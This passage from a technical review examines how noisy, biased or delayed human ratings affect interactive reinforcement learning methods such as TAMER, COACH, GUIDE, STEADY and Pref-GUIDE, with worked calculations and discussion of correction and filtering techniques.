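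So the link between ability and the evaluator's contribution could be very strong even though the measured correlation is only 0.45. But the correction is only as accurate as the two percentages it uses, and nobody has measured either.

The best solution is to have each evaluator train two agents on the same task. The correlation between the first and second agents' results would estimate how much of the variance comes from the evaluator. For a maze game, this would add ten minutes per person. Repeating only the second phase, in which the reward model replaces the evaluator, would take no human time. Ji and Chen already restart training from the saved state at the end of the live phase, so they could run each person's agent several times from there. That would measure the effect of luck in the second phase, but not in the live phase.

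### Why high scorers might train better agents

The simplest explanation is that people who are good at picturing how shapes move give more accurate ratings. They may be quicker to see that a corridor leads nowhere, for example, and so may rate with less momentary error. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for Find Treasure, which they think requires spatial reasoning and predicting the agent's next moves.

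The explanation given for Hide-and-Seek, that people with faster reactions time their ratings better, is less convincing because simple reaction times don't differ enough. Most people take about a quarter of a second to click when a screen changes colour, and healthy adults typically differ by less than a tenth of a second. With a decision every half second, an extra delay of a tenth of a second would move only about one rating in five to a neighbouring decision. People may differ much more in how long they take to judge a move, which the reflex test doesn't measure.

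High scorers may also have understood the task better. An evaluator who realises early that exploring is the best way to find the chest will consistently reward it, while one who thinks the agent should keep to the centre of the map will consistently reward the wrong thing. In that case, the difference between evaluators is mostly bias, and more ratings from the weaker evaluator wouldn't help.

Differences in effort could also produce the correlation. Participants took the tests and trained the agents in the same session, which lasted an hour and a half in the CREW study. Someone who slept badly or only wanted the $20 would probably do worse at both. Experience with video games could have the same effect, because all six tests take place on a screen, mostly under time pressure, and so does the training.

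Pratt School of Engineering claims more than the data show when it states that certain abilities "significantly influenced" how well people guided the agent. It also suggests training people in these abilities, which would be worthwhile if better spatial reasoning leads to better ratings. If effort explains the result instead, practising mental rotation would not improve ratings, and paying people for good ratings might work better.

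One of Ji and Chen's results about the ratings themselves doesn't fit the accuracy explanation well. They trained a separate reward model on each of 50 people's ratings and had the models vote on which of two clips showed better behaviour. They then counted the winning votes from each group of evaluators. If high scorers' ratings were much more accurate, their models should have been on the winning side more often. The 15 highest scorers made up 30% of the evaluators and supplied 30.8% of the winning votes in Bowling, 29.9% in Find Treasure and 31.0% in Hide-and-Seek. The 15 lowest scorers supplied 30.0%, 29.8% and 29.0%.

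Suppose the average model voted with the winning side 70% of the time. In Hide-and-Seek, the top group's models would then have done so about 72% of the time and the bottom group's about 68%. In Find Treasure, the rates would have been practically equal, even though the CREW study found the most links with test scores in that game.

This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the winning side in the vote is the majority, which can be wrong and might often outvote evaluators who understand the task unusually well. Second, a reward model averages over many ratings from the same person, which removes some of the momentary error before the vote. High scorers could therefore have given less noisy ratings and helped the agent more during the live phase, yet ended up with reward models much like everyone else's. Still, these figures show no sign of a large difference in what the two groups wanted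 the agent to do.

A researcher could answer the question more directly from the existing recordings. In both maze games, the expert-designed reward gives a value for every decision, so each person's ratings could be correlated with it, first with no delay and then with the ratings moved back by half a second, one second, and so on. The delay with the highest correlation would estimate how long that person takes to respond, and the correlation at that delay would indicate how well their ratings follow the task. If high test scores went with high peak correlations, the better agents would likely be due to more accurate ratings or a better understanding of the task. If high scores went with delays closer to the one second assumed in GUIDE, timing would be the more likely reason.

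The expert's reward is only one view of good play, and judging evaluators against it would unfairly penalise those who deliberately praise a weak agent for improving. Agents also differ in how varied their behaviour is, and a high correlation is harder to get when an agent behaves much the same way throughout. Having everyone rate the same recorded episodes would avoid the second problem, and having them rate each episode twice would also show how much of the difference between people is momentary error. Giving the cognitive tests on a different day would help separate ability from how alert or motivated someone was during the session.

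## How noisy ratings slow or spoil learning

Suppose an evaluator in Find Treasure rates a move 0.3 higher than it deserves. TAMER averages the mistake with other ratings of similar moves. COACH immediately makes the move more likely. GUIDE treats the extra 0.3 as reward, which the agent then tries to earn again.

### Errors in a prediction

TAMER trains its model to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. For a move with many ratings, the best prediction is their average, so rating errors cancel out if they are too high as often as they are too low.

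Ranking two moves reliably takes more ratings when the moves are closer in quality. Suppose the error variance is 0.08, the illustrative figure used earlier, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28. If one move deserves 0.6 and another −0.2, a single rating of each puts them in the right order 98% of the time. If they deserve 0.6 and 0.4, single ratings get the order right only 69% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 11 ratings of each.

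The agent may never collect those 11 ratings, because it takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly gives the 0.6 move a first rating of 0.2. The agent switches to the 0.4 move, whose prediction settles near 0.4, and has no reason to try the better move again. An overrated move gets corrected because the agent repeats it and receives new ratings, but an underrated move can stay underrated unless the agent explores or learns about it from similar moves.

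A neural network may also fail to average the ratings at all. In a maze with random starting points, the agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so the network has to combine ratings of similar states. But Li, Das and Taylor (2024) point out in *CANDERE-COACH*, a paper on learning from incorrect feedback, that deep networks can easily memorise noise. If a network reproduces each of 1,200 ratings exactly, it reproduces their errors too.

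GUIDE has a safeguard against this. Zhang and colleagues hold out one in five trajectories from the reward model's training data and use how well the model predicts those ratings to decide when to stop training. Holding out whole trajectories is sensible because a pointer that is too high tends to stay too high. If they had held out scattered single ratings, a model could have predicted them well by copying the errors in neighbouring ratings. The check can't detect an offset or a misunderstanding of the task, though, because the same evaluator rated both the training and the held-out trajectories.

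### Errors in a policy update

COACH changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each rating $f$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the rating is the true advantage plus an error, $f = A + e$, the update splits into a correct part and an incorrect part:

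$$\Delta\theta = \alpha A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) + \alpha e\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Rating errors that average to zero for every action don't change the average direction of learning, but they make each step less reliable. This gets worse as the agent improves, because the advantage of a good action shrinks while the errors don't.

In the earlier example of a junction, with returns divided by ten to fit the rating scale, the advantage of going left is 0.5 when the agent goes left half the time and 0.1 when it goes left 90% of the time. If the rating error has a standard deviation of 0.28, a correct left turn gets a negative rating about 4% of the time at first and 36% of the time later. So even an evaluator who rates exactly as COACH requires gives mostly noise once the agent has nearly mastered the task.

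The update is also larger for actions the policy rarely chooses. For a policy that chooses between two actions in the standard way, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the chosen action. When the agent goes left 90% of the time, a mistaken rating of a right turn therefore moves the policy nine times as far as the same mistake about a left turn.

Constant offsets should do little harm in theory. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH still converges if ratings are too high or too low by an amount that depends only on the state, not on the action. Extra praise pushes up the probability of each action the agent tries, and on average these pushes cancel out. But they cancel only if the agent samples its actions from its policy. In Deep COACH, the agent always takes the most probable action, because Arumugam and colleagues found that random mixtures of actions were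 too hard for a person to judge. The pushes then don't cancel, and a generous evaluator strengthens whatever the agent already does.

A single mistaken rating can also affect many actions. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one rating can reinforce a whole sequence. In the robot experiments, MacGlashan and colleagues used one trace for ratings of +1 and −1, which lost half its strength in under half a second, and another for ratings of +4, which took nearly four minutes to fade by half. The trainer taught each behaviour in less than two minutes, so a mistaken +4 would have reinforced almost everything the robot had done up to then. Deep COACH also stores rated stretches of behaviour and learns from them repeatedly, so one wrong rating enters many updates.

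### Errors in a reward

GUIDE's agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with each reward counting 1% less than the one before (a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99). Errors in the ratings therefore add up over an episode. For a 30-step episode in Find Treasure, independent errors with standard deviation $s$ give the total an error of

$$s\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{29}\gamma^{2k}} \approx 4.8\,s$$

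while a constant offset $b$ adds

$$b\sum_{k=0}^{29}\gamma^{k} \approx 26\,b$$

With $s = 0.28$, the independent errors amount to about 1.4 points. An offset of 0.2, which looks smaller in any single rating, adds 5.2. (If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, the first figure rises from 4.8$s$ to about 17$s$.)

An error of 1.4 points is modest for this task, where one attempt may earn 2 points and the next −30, depending on where the character starts. The algorithm already has to average over that much variation, so independent rating errors are probably not GUIDE's main problem.

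Offsets are more serious because the total they add grows with the length of the episode. With an offset of 0.2 from a generous evaluator, an agent that finds the chest in 8 steps collects about 1.5 points from the offset and one that never finds it collects 5.2, so the offset rewards failure more than success.

A high enough offset can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the agent can take a safe route that reaches the chest in 20 steps, or a risky one that reaches it in 6 steps four times out of five and otherwise wastes all 30. Ignoring the discount, the environment's reward favours the risky route:

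$$10 - 20 = -10 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.8\,(10-6) - 0.2\times 30 = -2.8$$

If the evaluator rates every step 0.9, a step costs only 0.1 and the safe route becomes better:

$$10 - 2 = 8 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.8\,(10-0.6) - 0.2\times 3 \approx 6.9$$

The evaluator has cancelled most of the penalty for taking time, so the agent has little reason to hurry. This isn't necessarily bad, because Zhang and colleagues judge agents in the maze games by how often they succeed, and the safe route succeeds more often. But the agent is now pursuing a goal that the evaluator never chose and that differs from the one in the environment's reward.

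Overly generous ratings seem to be common. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), describe a bias among human trainers towards giving positive reward. In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, this creates what they call positive circuits. The agent can keep earning approval by walking in circles, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the approval. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 0.1 per step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, as much as an immediate reward of 10 for reaching the goal. With a factor of 0.9, the stream is worth only 1. Knox and Stone conclude that agents should discount future human reward heavily in such tasks. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, their later article with six experiments, also supports this. TAMER goes furthest, ignoring future ratings altogether.

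GUIDE's discount factor is high enough for positive circuits to occur, but the step penalty and time limit prevent the worst effects in its maze games. A designer who removed the step penalty would probably also have to lower the discount factor.

### How many labels it takes to outvote the wrong ones

Binary feedback makes the cost of errors easy to calculate. Let the correct label $f$ be +1 or −1, and suppose each label is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average label is then

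$$(1-p)f + p(-f) = (1-2p)f$$

A flip rate of 10% shrinks the average signal to 80% of its size, and a rate of 40% shrinks it to 20%. At any rate below 50%, the average still has the correct sign, so a learner with unlimited labels would get every action right, but when labels are few, the wrong ones can easily be in the majority.

For a majority of $n$ labels to be correct 95% of the time, $n$ has to be roughly

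$$n \approx 1.645^2\,\frac{4p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2}$$

This approximation is poor for small numbers, so the table gives exact values for the first two rows.

| Flip rate | Average label for a good action | Labels for a 95% reliable majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 7 |
| 30% | 0.4 | about 15 |
| 40% | 0.2 | about 65 |

The number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the error rate grows. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the number, while raising it from 30% to 40% more than quadruples it.

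In the robot study by Yu and colleagues, about one binary label in seven contradicted the person's usual opinion. If errors at that rate are independent, a majority vote of three labels matches the usual opinion just under 95% of the time, and a vote of five exceeds 95%. A few labels are therefore enough if the usual opinion is correct. But five labels affected by the same lapse of attention provide little more information than one, and collecting more labels does not correct a mistaken belief about the task.

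### Flipping labels on purpose

Li and colleagues tested Deep COACH with deliberately wrong labels in three simple tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a rod from falling over. In Door Key, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In Lunar Lander, it fires thrusters to land a spacecraft.

The evaluator was a program that compared the learner's actions with those of an expert agent trained beforehand for each task. At fixed intervals, it gave +1 if the learner chose the expert's action and −1 if it didn't. The researchers flipped each label with a probability of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40%, and ran each condition ten times. In one set of runs the program gave feedback throughout training, and in another it stopped after a fixed number of labels.

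With unlimited labels in Cart Pole, more flips meant slower learning or worse performance, but the agent could still learn at 40%. With a limited number of labels, its performance deteriorated badly, and it even lost what it had already learned. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander. In Door Key, the return at 40% flips reached about 0.4 after 50,000 steps with unlimited labels but levelled off around 0.2 with a limited number. The damage in Door Key looks smaller partly because even an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

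The calculation above explains the difference between the two conditions. If labels keep arriving, each kind of situation eventually gets the 65 or so it needs, and the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. A budget that is just large enough when 10% of labels are flipped is about twenty times too small when 40% are. Li and colleagues explain the difference the same way, using the law of large numbers.

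A shortage of labels explains why the agent stops improving, but not why it gets worse. It probably gets worse because Deep COACH keeps training on stored labels after new ones run out. Suppose a situation has five labels, each with a 40% chance of being flipped. There is a 32% chance that most of them are wrong, in which case each replay moves the policy further in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the fact that unlearning appeared when the label budget was limited.

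Noisy labels also hurt agents that predict the labels instead of using them as policy updates. In Cart Pole, Deep TAMER did much worse when 30% of the labels were flipped.

In one respect, the scripted labels are easier to learn from than accurate human ratings would be. COACH is meant to receive the advantage, which shrinks towards zero as the agent masters the right action, but the program keeps giving +1 for that action. The test therefore leaves out the loss of signal late in training.

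### Undoing a known pattern of errors

If researchers know how often an evaluator makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, worked out how. Let $e_+$ be the probability that a good action gets the bad reward $r_-$, and $e_-$ the probability that a bad action gets the good reward $r_+$. The learner replaces each observed reward with a substitute:

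$$\hat r = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} \quad\text{when it observes } r_+$$

$$\hat r = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} \quad\text{when it observes } r_-$$

Suppose a lenient evaluator praises 40% of bad moves and criticises only 5% of good ones. If praise is originally worth +1 and criticism −1, the corrected rewards are 1.18 and −2.45. Criticism counts for more because this evaluator gives it rarely and usually when it is deserved. A good move now earns the correct average reward of 0.95 × 1.18 − 0.05 × 2.45 = 1, and a bad move earns −1.

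For more than two reward levels, a table called a confusion matrix lists the probability of observing each level given each true level. The learner multiplies the list of reward values by the inverse of this matrix. The method fails if the matrix has no inverse. With two levels this happens when $e_+ + e_- = 1$, because praise is then equally likely after good and bad moves. The method still works for an evaluator who is wrong 90% of the time, because the correction reverses the labels.

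Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still finds the best policy with the substitute rewards. The substitutes remove the bias, but they can't restore the lost information, and they vary more than the true rewards. At a symmetric flip rate of 40%, labels of +1 and −1 become +5 and −5, and the guaranteed upper limit on the experience needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8)² = 25.

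Their version of Cart Pole shows when the correction matters. The true reward is +1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200, and they turned some of these rewards into −1. A variant of the deep Q-network (DQN) averaged a score of 168.6 at a noise rate of 30% and only 11.8 at 70%. If the noise rate is the share of rewards that change sign, the average reward per step is 0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. At 70%, each step therefore lowers the total reward on average, and the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible. An agent that pushes the cart at random lasts about 20 steps, so a score of 11.8 suggests that the agent had learned to drop the pole quickly. With the correction, it scored 195.2.

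With only two reward values, the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards. This wouldn't change which policy was best if every episode contained the same number of ratings and no other reward. The correction matters when behaviour affects episode length, as in Cart Pole, or when the ratings are added to another reward. Both are true of GUIDE in the maze games.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the idea to agents that operate desktop software. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot of each attempt whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers estimated the model's error rates by comparing its judgements with correct answers on a separate set of tasks. Training with corrected judgements raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over training with raw ones.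 Since each attempt got only one rating, the correction can hardly have changed which policy was best, so the gain presumably came from how the size of the reward affects the training algorithm.

### Why human error is hard to invert

Sumyk and Kosovan's evaluator is a fixed network, so they could measure its error rates once and use them throughout training, but a person's error rates can change within minutes.

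Suppose a researcher tests an evaluator before a session and finds that they mislabel 10% of good moves and 10% of bad ones. Dividing each label by 0.8 then gives the right averages. Halfway through the session the evaluator becomes lenient, praising half of all bad moves and criticising 5% of good ones. The average label for a bad move is now zero, and it stays at zero after the correction when it should be −1. A symmetric rise in errors would do less damage because it would shrink both averages towards zero equally.

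An evaluator's errors can also depend on what the agent is doing. If the evaluator stops watching whenever the agent explores sensibly, the error rate is high for good moves in open corridors and low for bad moves in dead ends. A single matrix of error rates for the whole session averages over these situations, so it is wrong for each.

The method also assumes there is a true reward to recover. In MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, participants praised or criticised the same move depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. A correction that used the early praise as the true reward would treat the later criticism as error.

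Wang and colleagues can estimate the matrix without knowing the true rewards, provided the true reward for each state and action never varies. They collect repeated rewards for the same state and action, treat the most common value as the true one, and count how often the others differ from it. For games with images as input, they treat neighbouring frames as the same state. On five Atari games, this raised average scores by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%, compared with uncorrected rewards. But they generated the errors at random. If a GUIDE evaluator looks away with the pointer at 0.6, neighbouring frames all get 0.6, and the method would put this evaluator's error rate at zero.

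Finer scales also need more data. A scale from 0 to 10 has 11 levels, so its matrix contains 110 separate probabilities. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and allows errors that change the best policy, but it still describes those errors with a matrix of fixed probabilities. Some such assumption about the errors is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and others that every agent can be misled if the errors can take any form.

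### When the evaluator leaves

During a live session, later ratings can correct an overrated move. In GUIDE, this correction stops when the reward model takes over from the human rater. If the model has learned to overrate a move by 0.3, it adds 0.3 too much to the reward every time the agent makes that move.

More training doesn't correct the errors of a fixed model that rates in the evaluator's place, because the model repeats the same errors each time, whereas independent errors in live ratings average out over many episodes. In Ji and Chen's experiments, the agent trained for 50 minutes after the evaluator had left, making about 6,000 decisions with no new human ratings.

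The agent also tends to choose the behavior that the model overrates most. Suppose ten routes through the maze are equally good, and the model's average error per step on each route has a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the model will overrate the route that looks best by 0.15 per step, or about 4.5 points over a 30-step episode. A live evaluator might notice that the agent kept repeating one route and lower the ratings, but the model can't make that correction.

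If the evaluator's standards changed during the session, the model's predictions fall between the old and new standards. For example, if the evaluator gave the same behavior equal numbers of 0.6 ratings early on and −0.4 ratings later, the model would predict about 0.1.

The agent may also reach situations that the evaluator never rated. In Li and colleagues' study, a network that checked labels for mistakes became less accurate as the agent explored new states, unless the network kept training. GUIDE's reward model probably has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues show examples of sensible predictions on new trajectories, but we can't tell from examples how often the model is wrong.

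One advantage of the handover is that the model, having averaged many ratings, is steadier than the person who gave them, because it has no lapses of attention and no reaction delay. If most of a person's error is momentary, the model's rewards could be more accurate than live ratings in familiar situations. GUIDE also keeps adding the environment's reward, so an agent misled by the model's errors still loses a point for every step it wastes.

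### How closely scripted errors resemble human ones

Most of the evidence about how noise affects learning comes from simulated raters programmed to make mistakes. This lets researchers set the error rate exactly and repeat each run, which they can't do with people. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every label had the same chance of being wrong, mistakes were equally common for good and bad actions, and the rate never changed, none of which is true of a tired person's ratings.

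Uniform flips probably exaggerate the harm in one way. People rarely mistake a disaster for a success, and most of their errors are about close calls. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates this by adding a random error to the value of each option before comparing the two. If each error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true values differ by $\Delta r$, the probability of choosing the wrong option is

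$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta r}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, options that differ by 0.05 get the wrong order 36% of the time, and options that differ by 0.5 about once in 5,000 comparisons. An agent loses little by confusing two moves of nearly equal value, so an error rate of 20% made up of close calls should do less damage than uniform flips at 20%.

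Human error is also worse than scripted error because it comes in runs and can be biased in one direction. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips of a robot opening a window, all from an expert's attempts, and asked which clip did more to achieve the task. People clearly preferred clips from later in the attempt. They seem to have judged partly by how close the robot was to finishing, not only by how well it was acting.

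If people evaluating an agent in a maze do the same, they will rate every action higher near the chest. TAMER could tolerate this, because the bonus applies to every action in a given state and leaves their order unchanged. COACH could too, as long as it samples its actions. GUIDE's agent would collect the bonus for each step it spent near the chest, which weakens its incentive to finish. A test with uniform flips can't reveal this difference between the algorithms.

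People sometimes give better feedback than a program. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on error-free synthetic ones. This was probably because people gave credit for progress towards the goal, which made the task easier to learn. So error-free synthetic feedback does not always set an upper limit on what human feedback can achieve.

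*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares simulated and human ratings most directly. Eight people rated recorded clips of simulated robots, and agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. The result is encouraging, but the participants rated the clips at their own pace, so the experiment had no reaction delays and no agent that changed as they watched. The method also uses only the order of the ratings, so it is insensitive to offsets.

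Such comparisons are less common than they should be. The same paper cites a review in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than the authors. The review covers comparisons of clips, but according to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier studies of live ratings had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. Li and colleagues leave a study with human participants to future work.

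Researchers could use the expert-designed reward in GUIDE's maze games to find out which human errors matter most. They could scale that reward to the range of the ratings and add one fault at a time: an offset, a delay of one decision, a ten-second lapse with the last value held, or a slow drift. They could set the size of each fault using recordings from the 50 evaluators. Comparing the resulting agents with human-trained agents would show how much of the gap each fault can explain.

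## Filtering one evaluator's ratings

If noisy ratings slow an agent's learning, one remedy is to filter them first. There are no correct ratings to compare them with, so a filter has to rely on an assumption about how people rate or about the task. Researchers have tried several assumptions, and a filter can do more harm than good when its assumption is wrong.

### STEADY: finding each person's line between good and bad

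In the study with repeated robot clips, Yu and colleagues also tested a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). They assume that an evaluator's ratings fall into two groups, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour they dislike. The cutoff between the groups varies by person, so a 6 can be mild praise from one evaluator and a complaint from another.

STEADY splits the first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group. It then puts each new rating into whichever group makes the two differ most. It measures this difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the ratings in one group would have to move to match the other. When every positive rating is above every negative one, this equals the difference between the two groups' averages.

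Suppose the positive group is 7, 8 and 9, the negative group is 2, 3 and 4, and the next rating is a 6. Adding it to the positive group gives averages of 7.5 and 3, a distance of 4.5. Adding it to the negative group gives 8 and 3.75, a distance of 4.25. The first distance is larger, so the 6 counts as positive.

When the groups are the same size, the dividing line is halfway between their averages. A larger group takes in more of the borderline ratings because one extra rating changes its average less. With 30 positive ratings averaging 8 and 10 negative ones averaging 3, the line is at about 4.3 instead of 5.5. If the groups overlap, STEADY also swaps the lowest rating in the positive group with the highest in the negative group.

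Each rating then gets a weight. Let $A$ be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and $B$ the share that lies between the group's average and the rating itself. The published formula is

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 1 + A + B & \text{if the rating is on the far side of its group's average} \\ 1 - A + B & \text{if it is on the side facing the other group} \end{cases}$$

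An emphatic rating with $A = 0.45$ and $B = 0.3$ gets a weight of 1.75. The second line looks like a misprint, because it gives more weight to more doubtful ratings. With $A = 0.45$, a rating just below the positive average ($B = 0.1$) gets 0.65, and a much more doubtful one ($B = 0.4$) gets 0.95. Changing the last plus to a minus would give 0.45 and 0.15, which fits the stated aim of measuring confidence.

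The agent learns from the weight, which takes a plus or minus sign depending on the group. STEADY doesn't require changes to the learning algorithm, so it works with methods designed for binary feedback.

To test it, Yu and colleagues trained one TAMER agent on each person's ratings of the recorded clips, giving 45 agents per condition. They ran each agent ten times on the real robot, with possible returns from −50 to 14.

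| What the agent learned from | Average return compared with STEADY |
| --- | --- |
| Binary feedback (from a different 45 people) | 4.22 lower |
| Scalar ratings, with everything above 5 counted as good | 4.99 lower |
| Raw scalar ratings, minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Scalar ratings compared with the average of a sliding window | 6.07 lower |

All four differences are statistically significant. Converting ratings to good and bad at a fixed midpoint was barely better than using the raw numbers, so the benefit must come from setting the cutoff separately for each person, from the weights, or from both. The experiment did not test either one alone.

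STEADY needs examples of both good and bad behaviour from the start. In Find Treasure, 20 ratings take ten seconds, and a new agent may spend all of that time pacing. If the evaluator's pointer hovers between −0.6 and −0.4, STEADY will turn the −0.4 ratings into praise. Better behaviour later would correct the groups, but the agent will already have learned from the early labels.

STEADY also can't detect a lapse of attention, because a pointer left at 0.6 looks like steady approval. The robot clips had no late ratings or pointers left in one place, and Yu and colleagues say they did not address changes over longer periods.

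### Pref-GUIDE Individual: comparing only nearby moments

Ji and Chen assume that an evaluator's standard may change over ten minutes but stays about the same for five seconds, so their method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, only compares ratings given close together in time. It works on the ratings from a finished GUIDE session and replaces the reward model that takes over from the evaluator.

The method takes a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs of ratings in it. A pair is a tie, with a label of 0.5, if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, which is 0.1 on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1. Otherwise, the label is 1 if the first moment has the higher rating and 0 if the second does. The window then moves forward by one rating.

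A reward model $r$ learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that moment $A$ is better than moment $B$ to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If moments like $A$ beat moments like $B$ in 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference in score is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If each wins half the time, the difference is zero.

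Three moments from one window show how this deals with an offset and with a parked pointer:

| What the character does | Evaluator's opinion | Rating with an offset of +0.3 | Rating with the pointer parked at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explores a corridor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hesitates | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Enters a known dead end | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The offset raises all three ratings equally, so it changes none of the comparisons. Slow drift also nearly cancels out, because it changes little within five seconds. The parked pointer produces three ties. GUIDE's original reward model would learn from the parked pointer that entering the dead end is worth 0.6, whereas Pref-GUIDE records only that the three moments are equally good.

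These ties are still wrong, but they can't reverse a ranking. Suppose exploring beats the dead end in 90% of attentive comparisons, and lapses turn 40% of all comparisons into ties. The average label is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the difference in score falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

Moves can be ranked in the wrong order when the evaluator starts watching again. If the first considered rating is 0.3 for a sensible move, a dead end that kept its rating of 0.6 ranks above it. A ten-second lapse produces 20 unchanged ratings. Within the lapse, these form 135 pairs, all harmless ties. At each end of the lapse, another 45 pairs compare a rating from inside it with one from outside, and their order may be right or wrong.

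### How well the comparisons work

With the 15 evaluators who scored highest on the cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual trained better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure. Since the 50 include the top 15, the average gap for the other 35 must have been larger than the gap for the whole group.

Ji and Chen attribute the loss to biased and noisy evaluators, but the size of the tie margin suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose two moves differ by 0.2 in quality and each rating has the illustrative error variance of 0.08 used earlier. If the errors are independent, the comparison is right 60% of the time, wrong 23% and otherwise a tie. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is right 79% of the time and wrong less than 1%. The method may therefore work for people who move the pointer smoothly but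 fail for those whose pointer jitters, though nobody has tested this.

The robot study also suggests that a 5% margin is narrow. On a scale from 0 to 10, 5% is half a point, and people who rated the same clip again gave it a different whole number about three times in four. Those ratings were 15 minutes apart, so people are probably more consistent over five seconds. Ji and Chen acknowledge that using one margin and one window length for everyone is a limitation, and suggest setting both for each person in a warm-up phase.

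Ji and Chen also tested the method with each part removed. Agents did worse when comparisons could span the whole session, and also when every small difference counted as a preference. Both parts evidently help, but the tests included only the top 15 evaluators, for whom the method already worked.

Most of the comparisons are repeats, so the model has less to learn from than their number implies. About 1,200 ratings give 1,191 windows and 53,595 comparisons, but only 10,755 different pairs. Two neighbouring decisions appear together in nine windows, while two decisions 4.5 seconds apart appear together in only one. Unless the software removes duplicates, the model therefore depends most on comparisons between neighbouring decisions, which are also the ones a delay error damages most. In the earlier example of an evaluator who responds half a second later than GUIDE expects, the dead end gets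 0.6 and the recovery from it gets −0.4, so the comparison favours the dead end.

Comparing only nearby moments also discards information about longer stretches of behaviour. Five seconds of exploring rated a steady 0.6 and five seconds of pacing rated a steady −0.6 both produce nothing but ties. The model can learn that exploring is better only from windows in which the agent switches between the two.

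The scores have no natural zero either, because adding 10 to every $r$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In GUIDE, this arbitrary level can change the agent's behaviour just as a person's offset can, so the software has to set the level, for example by shifting the scores so that their average is zero.

A more basic problem arises if the evaluator's order of preference changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on training language models from human comparisons, examines how a rater's state affects their choices. If $p_s$ is the probability of preferring $A$ in state $s$, the Bradley-Terry model fits the average of $p_s$ over the states in the data. Suppose an evaluator prefers exploring to heading straight for a possible chest 90% of the time early on, but only 20% of the time later. If each period supplies half the comparisons, the average is 55% and the fitted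 scores differ by only 0.2. The model therefore scores the two options almost equally, although the evaluator had a clear preference in both periods.

Short windows don't prevent this, because the model trains on the early and late windows together. If an evaluator starts to penalise exploring because they have become stricter about everything, comparisons solve the problem. But if they now rank exploring below something they used to consider worse, the early and late comparisons contradict one another, as the raw ratings did.

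### Why a sliding window failed in one study and helped in another

A sliding window gave the worst results in the STEADY experiment but improved Pref-GUIDE, and the two studies used it differently. In the STEADY experiment, Yu and colleagues called a rating good if it was above the average of a 20-rating window and bad otherwise. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE records only which of two moments has the higher rating.

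Suppose the same move gets an 8 in two different parts of a session:

| Ratings in the window | Average | Label for the 8 from the average | What the pairs record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 9, 8, 9 | 8.75 | Bad | The 8 is worse than each 9 |
| 3, 2, 8, 4 | 4.25 | Good | The 8 is better than the 2, 3 and 4 |

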